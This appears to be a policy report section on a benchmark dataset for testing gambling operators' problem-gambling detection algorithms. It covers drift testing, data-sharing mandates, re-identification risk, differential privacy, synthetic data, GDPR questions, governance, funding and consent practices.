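To measure drift, the evaluator keeps a copy of each submitted program and runs it unchanged on every later version of the dataset. Suppose each version has 3,125 players, 500 of them at risk, and a program submitted in 2028 gets these results.

| Version | At-risk players found | Others wrongly flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
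| 2027.1 | 400 of 500 | 525 of 2,625 | 80% | 80% |
| 2028.1 | 385 of 500 | 499 of 2,625 | 77% | 81% |
| 2029.1 | 340 of 500 | 368 of 2,625 | 68% | 86% |

The fall to 77% could be chance, because the margin of error on the difference between two such samples is about 5 points, but the fall to 68% is too large to be chance. The program started above the 74% sensitivity and 69% specificity that Murch and colleagues derived from gamblers' ratings. Two versions of the dataset later, its sensitivity is below 74%, although its code has not changed.

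The evaluator should next lower the threshold until the program again finds 400 of the 500. If that produces about 525 false alarms, the program ranks players as well as before and needs only a new threshold, as in Quebec. If it produces 840, precision would be 32% instead of 43%. The program would have lost information, perhaps because a regulator banned a feature it relied on, and the company would have to rebuild the model.

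Testing a simple public model alongside the company's program helps to separate drift from luck. If both scores fall by a similar amount, gambling has probably changed. If only the program's score falls, the company may have tuned it too closely to the first test or built it on signals that didn't last.

### Does renewal require a law?

Ghaharian and colleagues argue that government mandates are "likely to be the most successful way" of getting periodic updates. This leaves room for other ways, and there are examples of them. Loto-Québec, the province's own gambling company, supplied account data for both Quebec samples. Auer and Griffiths have published studies of PGSI scores linked to casino records from 2021–2022 and from 2022–2023, and the papers mention no legal duty to share the data. A willing operator and a long-standing research team can evidently produce new datasets without a mandate.

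Neither case is a good model for a benchmark. A state-owned company has less to lose from publicity than a private one, and the Quebec team chose the dates itself. The casino in Auer and Griffiths's first study is anonymous, so rival teams can't ask it for newer records. A voluntary scheme could do better if operators signed five-year agreements with fixed delivery dates, and a trade association could make participation a condition of membership. But operators would have to sign before they knew how their algorithms would score.

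When data sharing is voluntary, operators whose algorithms do poorly in the first results have more reason to withdraw. For example, five operators might have algorithms with sensitivities of 85%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 40%, an average of 70%. If the worst one withdraws, the next year's average is 77.5%, and the industry can report progress although no algorithm has improved. Researchers can describe the gap that a refusal leaves in a one-off study, but withdrawals from a yearly series can produce a false trend. That risk is a stronger reason to make sharing compulsory than the difficulty of getting the data once.

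A mandate prevents such withdrawals only if it requires repeated delivery. The Massachusetts casino law sets no frequency, while the pending bill on sportsbooks would require data every year. A usable duty would set a frequency, a date for the first delivery and a penalty for missing it. The act would name the core fields and let the regulator add others each year, because a list fixed in 2027 would not cover a type of bet that operators invent in 2029. Regulators would need to publish format changes early enough for operators to adapt their systems before the year of play began.

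The duty also needs funding every year. Operators' record deliveries should get cheaper after the first one, but surveys won't, since each round would need about 28,000 new invitations. If a legislature funded only the first round, operators could keep delivering records on schedule, but there would be no new PGSI scores to test the algorithms against.

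## Can player records be shared without exposing the players?

A dataset for testing detection algorithms must contain exact times, amounts and survey answers, and those details can identify a player even after the operator removes their name. No known technique makes such records both safe for anyone to download and detailed enough for a full audit. A research body can still greatly reduce the risk, mainly by controlling who works with the records and what leaves its computers.

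### How three deposits identify a player

Data protection lawyers distinguish pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names but people may still be identifiable, from anonymised data, in which nobody can identify the people by means reasonably likely to be used. Player records without names are usually only pseudonymised, because a player's pattern of payments can be distinctive enough to identify them.

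De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, measured how easily a person can be singled out in three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people and 10,000 shops. The records had no names or account numbers, only a code, the shop, the day and the price. The researchers picked a few of one person's purchases at random and counted how many people in the data had made the same ones. Four purchases, known only by shop and day, matched a single person 90% of the time. Knowing the rough price as well raised the chance of a unique match by 22% on average.

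Blurring the records gave only limited protection. The researchers grouped the shops 350 at a time, widened each date to a 15-day window and put prices in broad bands, so that a purchase of $15.13 became "$5 to $16". Knowing four of a person's purchases was then enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but knowing ten was enough to single out more than 80%.

De Montjoye and colleagues looked for unique matches but did not try to name anyone. To do that, an attacker also has to learn about a person's purchases from another source and be fairly sure that the person is in the file. For gambling records, a bank statement can be enough.

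Suppose the wife of P-02917, the invented player in the specimen dataset, sees three of his deposits on a joint bank statement: €50 on 2 March, €35 on 9 March and €120 on 21 March. She also has a file of 100,000 players without names. Assume that 10% of players deposit on any given day and 30% in any given week, and that 20% of deposits are exactly €50, 3% exactly €35 and 2% exactly €120. If the file gives amounts in bands, assume that 60% of deposits are under €50, 30% are between €50 and €99, and 10% are larger. The table shows how many other players would match by chance.

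| Deposits she knows about | Exact dates and amounts | Exact dates, banded amounts | Weeks, banded amounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 2,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Two | 6 | 180 | 1,620 |
| Three | 0.01 | 1.8 | 49 |
| Six (three more like these) | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.02 |

With exact records, the wife has almost certainly found her husband's account. These numbers are based on the assumption that players deposit independently, but keen players deposit more often than others. If 1,000 players deposited every day, the expected number matching all three deposits would be about 0.12, so she would still usually find only him.

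She already knew about three of his deposits, but the file also shows her his deposits from an account she didn't know about, his losses, the nights he played until 4 a.m., and his answer to a survey question about whether gambling had harmed his health.

Banks, lenders and payment companies see the same deposits, and friends may have seen screenshots of bets. The operator can recognise its own customers in the file, so it could learn survey answers they gave after being promised that the operator would not see them.

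AI has made it easier to match player records with public posts on a large scale, so a safeguard that relies on nobody taking the trouble to search is weaker than it was in 2015. A bettor who posts a picture of a winning slip reveals the stake, the odds and often the time. Identifying thousands of bettors from such posts once meant reading years of forum threads and noting every mention of a win. A language model can now read the posts, extract the dates and amounts, and write the program that compares them with the shared records.

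### What section 97 would and would not prevent

Section 97, the Massachusetts law on casino records, requires names, street addresses, bank and credit details and part of the zip code to be removed. A thief could not use the research file to write to players or charge their cards, and a researcher could not look up a neighbour by name.

The removals protect players much less from somebody who already knows a little about them. The law leaves age, gender and region in the records. Suppose the region is a zip code with 10,000 adults, spread evenly across 60 ages and two genders. About 83 of them share any given age and gender, and if one in ten has a casino loyalty card, about eight are in the file. One more fact, such as a typical stake, may be enough to pick out the right player. Using a larger region would make this harder.

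The law also keeps the amounts wagered. If the file had yearly totals to the cent, a single number from a player's loyalty statement would probably match only one person. The commission is free to round the totals, which would prevent this.

The three-deposit attack would fail on a file with only the fields listed in section 97, which don't include deposits or clock times. But an evaluator needs both. Every field the commission adds to make the dataset useful for auditing also makes players easier to identify, so the list of removed fields can't be the main protection.

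Linking records across casinos adds to the risk, because each visit to another casino makes a player's pattern more distinctive. The codes can also reveal who the players are. If all three casinos use the same public program to turn a name and date of birth into a code, anyone with a list of the state's adults can run the program on it and match the codes to people. The usual remedy is to code the records a second time, with a secret key that neither the casinos nor the researchers hold. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission plans two rounds of anonymisation, one at the casino and another by its research partner, which would suit this method.

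### What exposure could cost a player

Gamblers in trouble often hide it, so a spouse could learn from a leak about a debt or a lost house deposit. That might prompt an overdue conversation, end a marriage or put someone in danger at home. Employers could also take an interest, especially where staff handle money. Under US security clearance guidelines, concealed gambling losses count against an applicant. A lender could refuse credit or charge more for it.

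Labelled records would be especially valuable to marketers. A file showing which players deposit again after a big loss also identifies people likely to respond to a bonus offer. An unlicensed site that matched even some of those players to email addresses could contact them directly, including those who had excluded themselves from licensed gambling.

False matches can also do harm. In the weekly version of the invented file, 49 other players fit the three deposits, so the wife might pick the wrong one and accuse her husband of a stranger's losses.

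Fear of exposure would also worsen the dataset's labels, because customers who doubted that their answers were private would refuse the survey or play down their problems.

### Coarser records

A research body can blur dates, amounts and personal details before anyone sees them. The table above shows that blurring makes players harder to identify, but six deposits are enough to identify the husband even in the most blurred version.

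Some fields can be made less precise with less harm to an audit than others. Hopfgartner and colleagues found that amounts of money did not improve their model once it included counts of behaviour, such as deposits per session, so sharing the amounts only as ranges may do little harm. Sharing only the week of each event, however, would hide late-night play and bursts of deposits.

Another option is to move each player's whole history by a random number of weeks, which preserves the time of day, the day of the week and the gaps between deposits. The wife would then have to look for the pattern "€50, seven days, €35, twelve days, €120" at every possible starting week. With 52 possible shifts, the expected number of chance matches rises from 0.01 to about 0.6. This protects players better, but she would still often find just one account. Unless the shifts were small, evaluators could no longer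 see how players reacted to a new rule or a World Cup.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A random procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

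No result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's records in the data as without them. At ε = 0.5 that factor is about 1.65, so a reader can learn very little from the results about whether P-02917 was in the test, whatever else they know. A smaller ε gives more protection.

The standard way to do this for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, whose typical size is 1/ε when one person can change the count by at most one. Suppose an algorithm found 400 of 500 at-risk players, and the evaluator adds noise to the 400 before publishing. The table gives the range that contains the noise 95% of the time and the effect of that noise on measured sensitivity. The last column gives the effect for a group with only 50 at-risk players.

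| ε | e^ε | Noise in the count | Effect with 500 at risk | Effect with 50 at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.72 | ±3 | ±0.6 points | ±6 points |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | ±6 | ±1.2 points | ±12 points |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | ±60 | ±12 points | useless |

With 500 at-risk players, sampling alone gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the noise added for privacy at ε = 0.5 hardly matters. For small groups, that noise can equal or exceed the sampling error.

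The protection also weakens with each result published about the same players. If an evaluator publishes 20 results, each at ε = 0.5, the guarantee for the whole set is ε = 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. The limits on submissions that keep companies from gaming a test therefore protect players as well.

Differential privacy works for published results, but it doesn't give an evaluator usable player histories. Enough noise to hide one player's whole year of bets would also obscure the sequence of losses and deposits that an algorithm has to recognise.

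### Synthetic players

A research body could instead train a program on the real records to generate artificial players with similar statistical patterns, as Zendle and Newall did with bank data. Ghaharian and colleagues see this as a way to enlarge a benchmark without exposing customers or commercial secrets. They add that the quality of the artificial data depends on the quality of the original data and on the assumptions built into the generator.

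Synthetic data can't solve the shortage of data on at-risk players. A program trained on the records of 100 such players can generate 10,000 artificial ones, but these contain no new information about how at-risk players behave. An evaluator who calculated the margin of error from all 10,000 would underestimate it.

Synthetic data can still expose players, because a generator can copy an unusual person's record almost exactly. The heaviest gamblers are the most unusual players and also the ones an audit most needs to represent. If the research body uses differential privacy to limit the copying, rare patterns in the data become less accurate.

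### How much protection distorts an audit

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested what happens when auditors receive protected or incomplete data. They built two algorithms as a company would and then audited them. One predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, using records of 25,835 people. The other predicted whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance, using 221,702 records.

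The auditor had to measure whether each algorithm treated Black and White people differently. The insurance data grouped Native Americans with Black people. One measure was the gap between the two groups in the rate of positive predictions. Another was the gap in sensitivity, which an evaluator would also compare between men and women who gamble.

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained each algorithm on 70% of the records and kept 30% for the audit.
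2. They measured the gaps on the complete audit data and calculated a 95% range, which served as the correct answer.
3. They degraded the audit data in one way at a time and measured the gaps again.
4. They repeated this over 100 random splits of the records and counted how often the new estimates fell inside the correct range.

They also made versions in which the algorithm was strongly biased, by reassigning most people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

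Auditors had one of three levels of access. Some got only the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each group. Others got individual records and could see the algorithm's predictions or run it themselves. The rest got individual records but had to rebuild the algorithm from a description. The table shows the average share of estimates inside the correct range for auditors with individual records.

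| Audit data | Auditor has the algorithm's predictions or can run it | Auditor rebuilds the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of the sample | 90% | not tested |
| 30% of the sample | 68% | 69% |
| 3% of the sample | 22% | 23% |
| 1 of 18 fields missing | 60% | 25% |
| 6 of 18 fields missing | 26% | 24% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| 5% of key values missing for that group | 37% | 26% |
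| 20% of key values missing for that group | 6% | 21% |

An auditor who rebuilds the algorithm uses 70% of the data for that, so even complete records gave only 69% in the last column. An estimate outside the range can still lead to the right conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues found serious misreadings very unlikely with a reasonable sample and complete records. The risk was higher with small samples. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, pointed to bias against the wrong group.

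Totals with differential privacy did well on the full audit samples, with 84% of estimates inside the range at ε = 0.05 and 95% at ε = 0.1. With only 1,000 people, the shares fell to 12% and 18%, though much of the drop came from the small sample rather than the noise. Zaccour and colleagues judged ε = 0.5 sufficient to avoid misreadings at that size.

Totals can also provide legal evidence. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals to compare how a childcare-benefit fraud algorithm had treated different groups, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

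Synthetic data did worst. For each of the four generators tested, on average only 4% to 9% of estimates fell within the correct range. One generator, PrivBayes, which uses differential privacy, produced data that suggested equal treatment however biased the algorithm was. The others captured some of the difference between mild and strong bias but always understated it. An operator could share such data in good faith and be wrongly cleared of bias.

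The experiments used two datasets, neither of which recorded a sequence of events. They compared two groups at a time, and the bias in the strongly biased versions was artificial. A generator designed for gambling records might do better. But measuring a gap between two groups is one of the simplest tasks in an audit, so synthetic data that fails at it is unlikely to preserve the far subtler pattern of a player chasing losses.

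The most useful result for a gambling mandate is that removing fields harmed the estimates when the auditor had to run the algorithm on the remaining data. The estimates did not change if the company had attached the algorithm's predictions beforehand. This is another reason to require operators to share their risk scores. An evaluator with the scores and the survey labels can measure sensitivity without seeing any deposits, and needs the detailed histories only to test other software on the same players.

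### Keeping the records in one place

In a secure research environment, approved researchers work on detailed records that they cannot take away, and staff check every table and chart before it leaves. Because the records keep their detail, the audit loses less accuracy than it would with blurred or synthetic records.

OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying patients' medical records, has researchers write their programs on dummy data, runs the programs on the real records, and gives the researchers only the results. A gambling benchmark could work the same way, and synthetic players would be good enough as dummy data. Vendors could use them to check that their software runs, and the evaluator would run the final test on real players.

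A vendor's sealed program could be written to leak customer data. For example, a risk score with twelve decimal places could hide a customer's stake in the last few digits. The evaluator should run the program without an internet connection, keep the individual scores, and send the vendor only its rounded overall results.

Even results published in good faith can expose a player. If a report gives a sensitivity of 100% for women over 70 at a small operator, and only two such women were at risk, anyone who knows that one of them took part in the survey has a good chance of guessing her score. Staff can withhold results for very small groups or add noise to those results.

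Running a secure environment takes money and staff time, since someone has to vet applicants and check the output, and a researcher may wait days for a chart. Anyone who wants to check another team's results also has to be admitted to the system. A secure environment doesn't protect players from a dishonest insider or a successful hacker, and it gathers many people's private information in one place. The research body can limit the damage by storing survey answers separately from betting records and joining them only for approved projects.

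These drawbacks seem worth accepting. Blurred and synthetic files are cheaper to distribute, but the simulated audits show that they can be badly misleading, and a file cannot be recalled once someone has downloaded it.

### Can the law compel operators to share?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its nearly identical British counterpart require an organisation to have one of six legal bases for using personal data. For an operator required to share data, the natural basis is compliance with a legal obligation. The regulator or research body that receives the records would normally rely on carrying out a task in the public interest.

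The obligation to share data has to come from EU or national law that has a clear purpose, serves the public interest and is proportionate. An act of parliament is the safest form. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office also accepts regulatory requirements that rest on a statute, so a licence condition from the Gambling Commission would probably qualify.

A legal obligation is a more secure basis for sharing player records than consent or "legitimate interests". If operators relied on consent, the customers with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse, and others could withdraw later. If operators relied on their own legitimate interests, as GamProtect's members do, every customer would have a right to object. Customers have no such right when the law requires the operator to share. They could still object to what a public research body then does with the records, but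 the GDPR allows the research to continue if it is necessary for a task in the public interest.

The principle of proportionality favours sharing samples of player records. A yearly test with about 28,000 invitations needs detailed records for those 28,000 people, and a regulator would have trouble justifying a copy of every bet by every customer in the country for that test alone. Developing a new model can justify sharing more data, and the Dutch researcher Charles de Leau received all the bets at 13 casinos.

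Operators may argue that data minimisation, the GDPR's rule against using more personal data than necessary, requires them to remove detail from the records. Zaccour and colleagues point out that the same rule requires data to be adequate for their purpose. Records with too little detail for a reliable audit would not meet that requirement.

### When gambling records become health data

The GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. It defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Gambling disorder is a recognised illness, so some player records clearly qualify and others are debatable.

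| Record | Health data? |
| --- | --- |
| Clinical diagnosis, like those in the Spanish project | yes |
| Account closure after a customer discloses an addiction | yes, as GamProtect's members accept |
| Answers to the PGSI | very probably, since one question is about harm to health |
| Self-exclusion | arguable, since some people exclude themselves out of annoyance |
| Operator's risk score | arguable, and more likely the more accurate the score |
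| Bets and deposits alone | probably not, unless somebody uses them to infer an illness |

The EU's Court of Justice has read the ban broadly. In 2022 it held that the name of an official's partner can count as sensitive data because it can reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies counts as health data, even when the medicines need no prescription and may be for somebody else. By that reasoning, a score that identifies probable gambling disorder looks like health data too. Neither ruling binds British courts, because both came after Brexit.

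A benchmark attaches survey scores to betting records, so its designers should assume that the whole dataset is health data. The GDPR still allows scientific research on such data if the research is based on a proportionate law with suitable safeguards, and Britain has an equivalent exception. Except in approved medical research, British law forbids researchers who use this exception from making decisions about particular people, so an evaluator who spotted a player in serious trouble could not simply tell the operator to close the account.

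### Pseudonymised data after *EDPS v SRB*

Whether the GDPR applies to coded records depends on who holds them. The leading case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced the names on some comments with codes and sent those comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU bodies, that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

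The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 4 September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, according to its press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). If pseudonymisation really prevents the recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach because the same file can be personal data in one organisation's hands and not in another's.

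The SRB still lost on the main point. The duty to inform people about recipients arises when an organisation collects their data, and it depends on whether that organisation can identify those people. The SRB could, so it should have told them about Deloitte. The court sent the case back to the lower court. It was applying the regulation for EU bodies, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

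A gambling operator is in the SRB's position. It knows who its customers are, so it has to tell them that their records will go to a research body, however well it codes the records. Even with coding, it still needs a legal basis for the transfer, as Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) notes about transfers in general.

It is less clear whether the records are personal data in the research body's hands. The body might argue that they are not, because it has no bank statements or key and its contract forbids it to identify anyone. But it would receive thousands of timed payments per person, which are much easier to match than the written comments Deloitte received. A prudent research body would treat the records as personal data. If it published them, they would be personal data for the wife with the bank statement.

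### The proposal to redefine personal data

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person.

IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion. They said a definition should state what personal data are rather than what they are not. They also opposed letting the Commission decide alone when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because that would determine the scope of the whole law.

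National governments took the authorities' side on the definition. The Council of the EU announced their negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the existing wording and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. An earlier Council working paper described a new Article 29a, under which the data protection authorities' joint board would issue an opinion on when coding effectively prevents others from identifying people. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reports that a September draft would also have made pseudonymised data non-personal for any organisation unable to identify the individual.

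The law has not changed yet. The European Parliament had not agreed its position when White wrote on 22 October and does not appear to have done so by early December. Final negotiations can't begin until it has.

If the Commission's version or the September draft became law, the GDPR would not apply to a research body that could not identify players. Sharing would get easier, but players would lose the GDPR's rules on security and on what the research body may do with their records. Legislators drafting a gambling mandate can protect players whatever the outcome by putting those protections in the mandate itself, including a ban on re-identifying players, with penalties for anyone who tries.

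## Who should run the dataset, and would players and operators trust it?

Somebody has to hold the players' records, decide who may use them and run the tests. Ghaharian and colleagues discuss giving this job to a government body, such as a regulator, or to a neutral third party, such as an international research institute or a data trust (an organisation that holds data on other people's behalf under agreed rules). They don't choose between the two. Operators already share lists of vulnerable customers, so an industry-run body is also possible.

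| | Regulator | University or data trust | Industry body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power to get records | can compel every licensed operator | has to ask, unless a law names it | members can refuse or leave |
| Reach | one jurisdiction | several countries | wherever its members operate |
| Money | fees, taxes or a levy | grants, some of them from operators | members |
| Main conflict of interest | may have approved or built the software under test | needs operators' goodwill for the next dataset | belongs to the companies under test |

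An industry body would get records most easily, but few people would believe its results. In the German focus groups described in *‘Out of sight, out of mind’*, most gamblers did not trust gambling companies to prevent harm, because doing so would reduce the companies' income. Some suspected that companies deliberately make safety tools ineffective. Focus groups can't show how common such views are, but regulators also do not believe the industry can regulate its own use of AI, according to the consultancy KPMG's *The State of AI in Gaming 2026* (2026).

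KPMG adds that regulators lack confidence in their ability to oversee AI, so a regulator may not have the staff to run a benchmark. It may also have a conflict of interest, as in Spain, where the regulator would be grading a model it had built. Nikkinen (2024), in *Player tracking in itself may not be enough*, argues that in Finland the government was in effect the gambling monopoly it regulated. The state operator, Veikkaus, was using its mandatory gambling card to sign up as many customers as it could before foreign competitors entered the market.

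A university or data trust is less exposed to these pressures. But unless the law requires operators to share data with it, a team that wants next year's records has a reason to be lenient with operators in this year's results.

Splitting the work would avoid most of these problems. The regulator would compel operators to deliver records, and a university would hold them and run the tests. Massachusetts has part of this arrangement for casinos, where the gaming commission collects the data and the state university stores it. Countries could also compare results without sending players' records abroad. Each national research body would run the same sealed programs on its own players' records and publish the totals, and an international institute would keep the definitions consistent.

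### Paying for it with the industry's money

GREO's *Systems of funding for gambling research* warns that voluntary contributions from gambling companies bring more industry influence than compulsory ones. Britain replaced its discretionary contributions with a statutory levy on 6 April 2025, according to the Responsible Gambling Council's *Sector Signals Report 1*.

*A framework for independent research using industry funding* (Andrews, 2026) describes a Massachusetts model in which gambling operators pay mandatory fees, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission awards research contracts through open competition, and a Research Review Committee oversees the work. Andrews is the commission's deputy director of research, so she is describing her own employer's scheme. According to Boston University, the scheme has produced more than 80 papers since 2013. Some findings reflect poorly on the state.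 For example, the public broadcaster GBH reported in *Research on gambling problems was central to Massachusetts casino law* (2023) that fewer people over time knew where to get help with a gambling problem. The commission also has to consider the research when it makes decisions about responsible gambling, according to its *Summary of Key Findings FY25*.

Keeping operators away from the funding did not protect the research from budget cuts. GBH describes a study that began before the state's casinos opened and followed about 3,000 residents. It cost just under $1 million a year and ended in 2019, after four follow-up surveys. Rachel Volberg, who leads the research, said another five years would have covered the arrival of sports betting. Mark Vander Linden of the gaming commission said money was only one reason for stopping; another was that more participants dropped out at each survey.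 A benchmark that drew a new random sample every year would avoid the dropout problem, but a legislature could cut its survey budget just as easily.

State agencies also disagree about who should control the money. In 2023 the commission had access to about a quarter of a $24 million fund, and its share was falling every year under an earlier agreement. A former chair, Steve Crosby, thought this was too little to carry out the legislature's research mandate. Victor Ortiz of the Department of Public Health wanted the money to stay with his department, as "a firewall between the industry and the public health work". His argument also applies to a benchmark, because the commission licenses the casinos whose software evaluators would test. The commission could compel the records, and the health department could pay for the surveys.

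Compulsory funding also creates a conflict of interest. GREO points out that research programmes benefit when gambling expands if they receive a share of its revenue. Nikkinen, for example, discloses that his research centre gets much of its money from Finnish gambling taxes. Legislators could weaken this incentive by giving the benchmark a fixed, inflation-linked sum instead of a percentage of revenue.

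### One tracker for every operator

In 2024 Philip Newall, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and Thomas Swanton proposed in the journal *Addiction* that a body independent of the industry should track each person's gambling across all operators. The same body could offer safety tools that work across operators, such as one limit for all of a person's accounts.

Newall (2024) similarly argued for a mandatory central payment system in Britain. He wrote that high-spending gamblers have active accounts with an average of six operators, so a central system would track and limit their spending better than the operators can. It would also give researchers "a wealth of data". A payment system would record deposits and withdrawals but not necessarily bets, so a benchmark would need the fuller tracking that he and Swanton proposed.

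Norway has a similar system, but a state monopoly runs it. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, which analyses Norwegian account records, recommends that other jurisdictions adopt universal tracking if a body independent of the industry runs it.

Four commentaries on the proposal appeared in the same journal. Newall and Swanton (2024), in *Stakeholders cannot simply wait for the gambling evidence-base to develop*, replied that policymakers, researchers and others would have to build such a system together to find out whether it reduces harm. They welcomed Queensland's announcement of a tracking system for its casinos. The system had many of the features they wanted and could eventually be used to test their opinions.

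| Objection in the commentaries | Would the Queensland system answer it? | Does it apply to a benchmark dataset? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A central store of gambling records would attract hackers, and lenders might get access | partly, by showing how secure one such system is | yes, but a sample exposes fewer people |
| Different governments regulate different kinds of gambling, with many operators in each | no, since it covers one state's casinos | less, since one regulator can start alone |
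| High-risk customers would leave for unregulated sites | partly, if researchers can see where casino customers go | probably not much |
| Nobody knows how to set a fair spending limit, and checks on wealth may discriminate by class | only if it sets such limits | no, since the dataset limits nobody |
| Tracking alone may do little, and measures that apply to all gamblers work better | yes, if researchers measure harm before and after | no, though a poor test result would support this view |

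Nikkinen, who made the last objection, suggested adding a personal gambling licence, which people would get by passing a theory test and could lose if problems arose.

The other objections come from a commentary by a researcher whose work the operator Kindred has supported. He preferred to have operators look for signs of harm, such as declined deposits, and show a regulator evidence that their systems work. Regulators would need something like a benchmark to judge that evidence, so his alternative strengthens the case for a benchmark.

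Universal tracking would probably produce the best dataset, because it would cover a person's gambling everywhere. But legislators should not delay a benchmark until universal tracking exists, because a yearly sample from each operator would raise fewer of these objections and could start much sooner.

### What operators would object to

The most predictable objection is that sharing data would expose trade secrets. An operator can share its risk scores without sharing its code and, as in Massachusetts, leave out the names of games. The playing records are also sensitive, because a rival could use them to work out which customers are worth the most. A mandate can address this by barring operators and vendors from the detailed records and giving them only test results.

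Operators also worry about competitors who do not have to share data, and a similar worry helped to delay the Massachusetts project. Requiring all licensed operators to start on the same date and share the same fields would treat them equally, though unlicensed operators would still avoid the work. Operators with poor published scores could lose some customers, but regulators shouldn't protect them from that, since the test is meant to show which systems miss people.

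Cost matters more for small operators. KPMG found that one in five gambling companies had dedicated staff for AI governance. Exempting small operators, as American mortgage law exempts small lenders, could leave out some of the weakest detection systems. Regulators could instead ask them for fewer fields, or for records every second year.

Liability is the hardest objection to answer. British operators paid £188 million in penalties between 2017 and March 2023, typically for failing to assess customers who were losing large amounts, according to *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*. Suppose a survey identifies 300 at-risk customers at one operator, and the operator's software had flagged only 180 of them. By sharing its data, the operator would have supplied evidence that it missed the other 120, some of whom might sue.

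Legislators could bar anyone from using the research copy in a case about an individual customer, but let the regulator keep its ordinary powers to inspect the original records. Operators would get no immunity, because customers and regulators could still build a case as they do now. The overall score should remain public. That would help operators with good systems, who currently struggle to prove that their systems are good, as Ghaharian and colleagues point out.

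A mandate also settles most doubts about whether operators may share records, though they would still be liable for sending the wrong records or failing to secure them.

### What players say, and what sites let them choose

There is little direct evidence on whether gamblers would accept a compulsory research dataset. People agreed to share their records with researchers in the Quebec studies and the British bank-record study, but those samples include only the people who said yes. The low response to operators' survey emails could reflect distrust or a lack of interest.

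In a submission on cashless gaming in Tasmania, Gainsbury (2024) noted that people would need technical support and reassurance about privacy before registering for gambling accounts. She recommended describing safety features in terms of choice and control. A survey invitation could use similar language, as long as it also made clear that some questions are about harm.

*Consent banners, dark patterns, and GDPR infringements in online gambling*, an audit by McGarrigle, Torrance and colleagues at Swansea University, suggests that players have good reason to be wary of operators. Between April and June 2025, the researchers visited 624 casino and betting sites licensed in Britain and recorded what each site sent to outside companies before they had responded to its consent banner, the pop-up that asks visitors to accept tracking.

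- On 67% of the sites, the page immediately sent a persistent code identifying the visitor to outside analytics or marketing services.
- On 24%, visitors had no way to refuse tracking.
- On 47%, the option to refuse was behind a second screen, and some sites required up to 15 clicks.
- Only 14% met all the legal criteria that the researchers applied.

The last figure is the researchers' assessment, not a court's. One researcher coded most of the banners, which leaves some room for error. The 67% is harder to dispute because it comes from logs of what the browser sent.

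The team then showed each of 615 British gamblers one of six banners on a mock betting site. Banners that hid the option to refuse roughly tripled or quadrupled the odds of accepting tracking, compared with a plain yes-or-no choice. For example, if 70% of people accepted with the plain banner, about 88% to 90% would accept with the option to refuse hidden. A more prominent "accept" button alone made no significant difference. People who accepted rated how well their choice matched their real preferences at 4.4 out of 10 on average, against 7.9 for those who refused. People with more severe gambling problems were not significantly more or less likely to accept.

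The audit covered website tracking, not account records, but it shows why operators should not be the ones to ask for research consent. An operator that wanted the dataset to fail could use the same tricks in reverse, with a large button for opting out of research and a hidden one for staying in. Operators that share data this freely for marketing are also in a weak position to cite privacy when they refuse researchers.

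### Does the dataset extend surveillance?

Bedford (2020), in *Cashless play in UK bingo*, argues that governments and academics, as well as companies, want to extract value from gambling data. Her main example is the bingo hall, where many players bring a set amount of cash and stop when it runs out, and staff who know the regulars can notice when something is wrong. Rules that push these players towards accounts and cards would make their play easier to track but might also make them spend more. The charity GambleAware has advised gamblers to leave their bank cards at home.

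This is a strong objection to making cash players register so that a dataset will be complete. It is weaker for online gambling, where every customer already has an account and a mandate would put existing records to a new use. Regulators could leave cash players out of the dataset and say so in the documentation.

*An Affordable Wager* (Bedford, 2023) examines British plans for gambling operators to share data with each other and for checks on whether people can afford to gamble. Bedford warns that companies may profit from the shared data and that the checks may fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged and closely watched.

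Massachusetts illustrates the second problem. GBH reports that a state study found Black residents about four times as likely as White residents to develop gambling problems, so even an accurate algorithm would flag Black players more often. Evaluators would want to know whether it also wrongly flagged them more often, but section 97 doesn't list race among the fields to keep. The research body could ask about race in its survey, but it would then be collecting more sensitive data to check for discrimination, and some players might reasonably refuse to answer.

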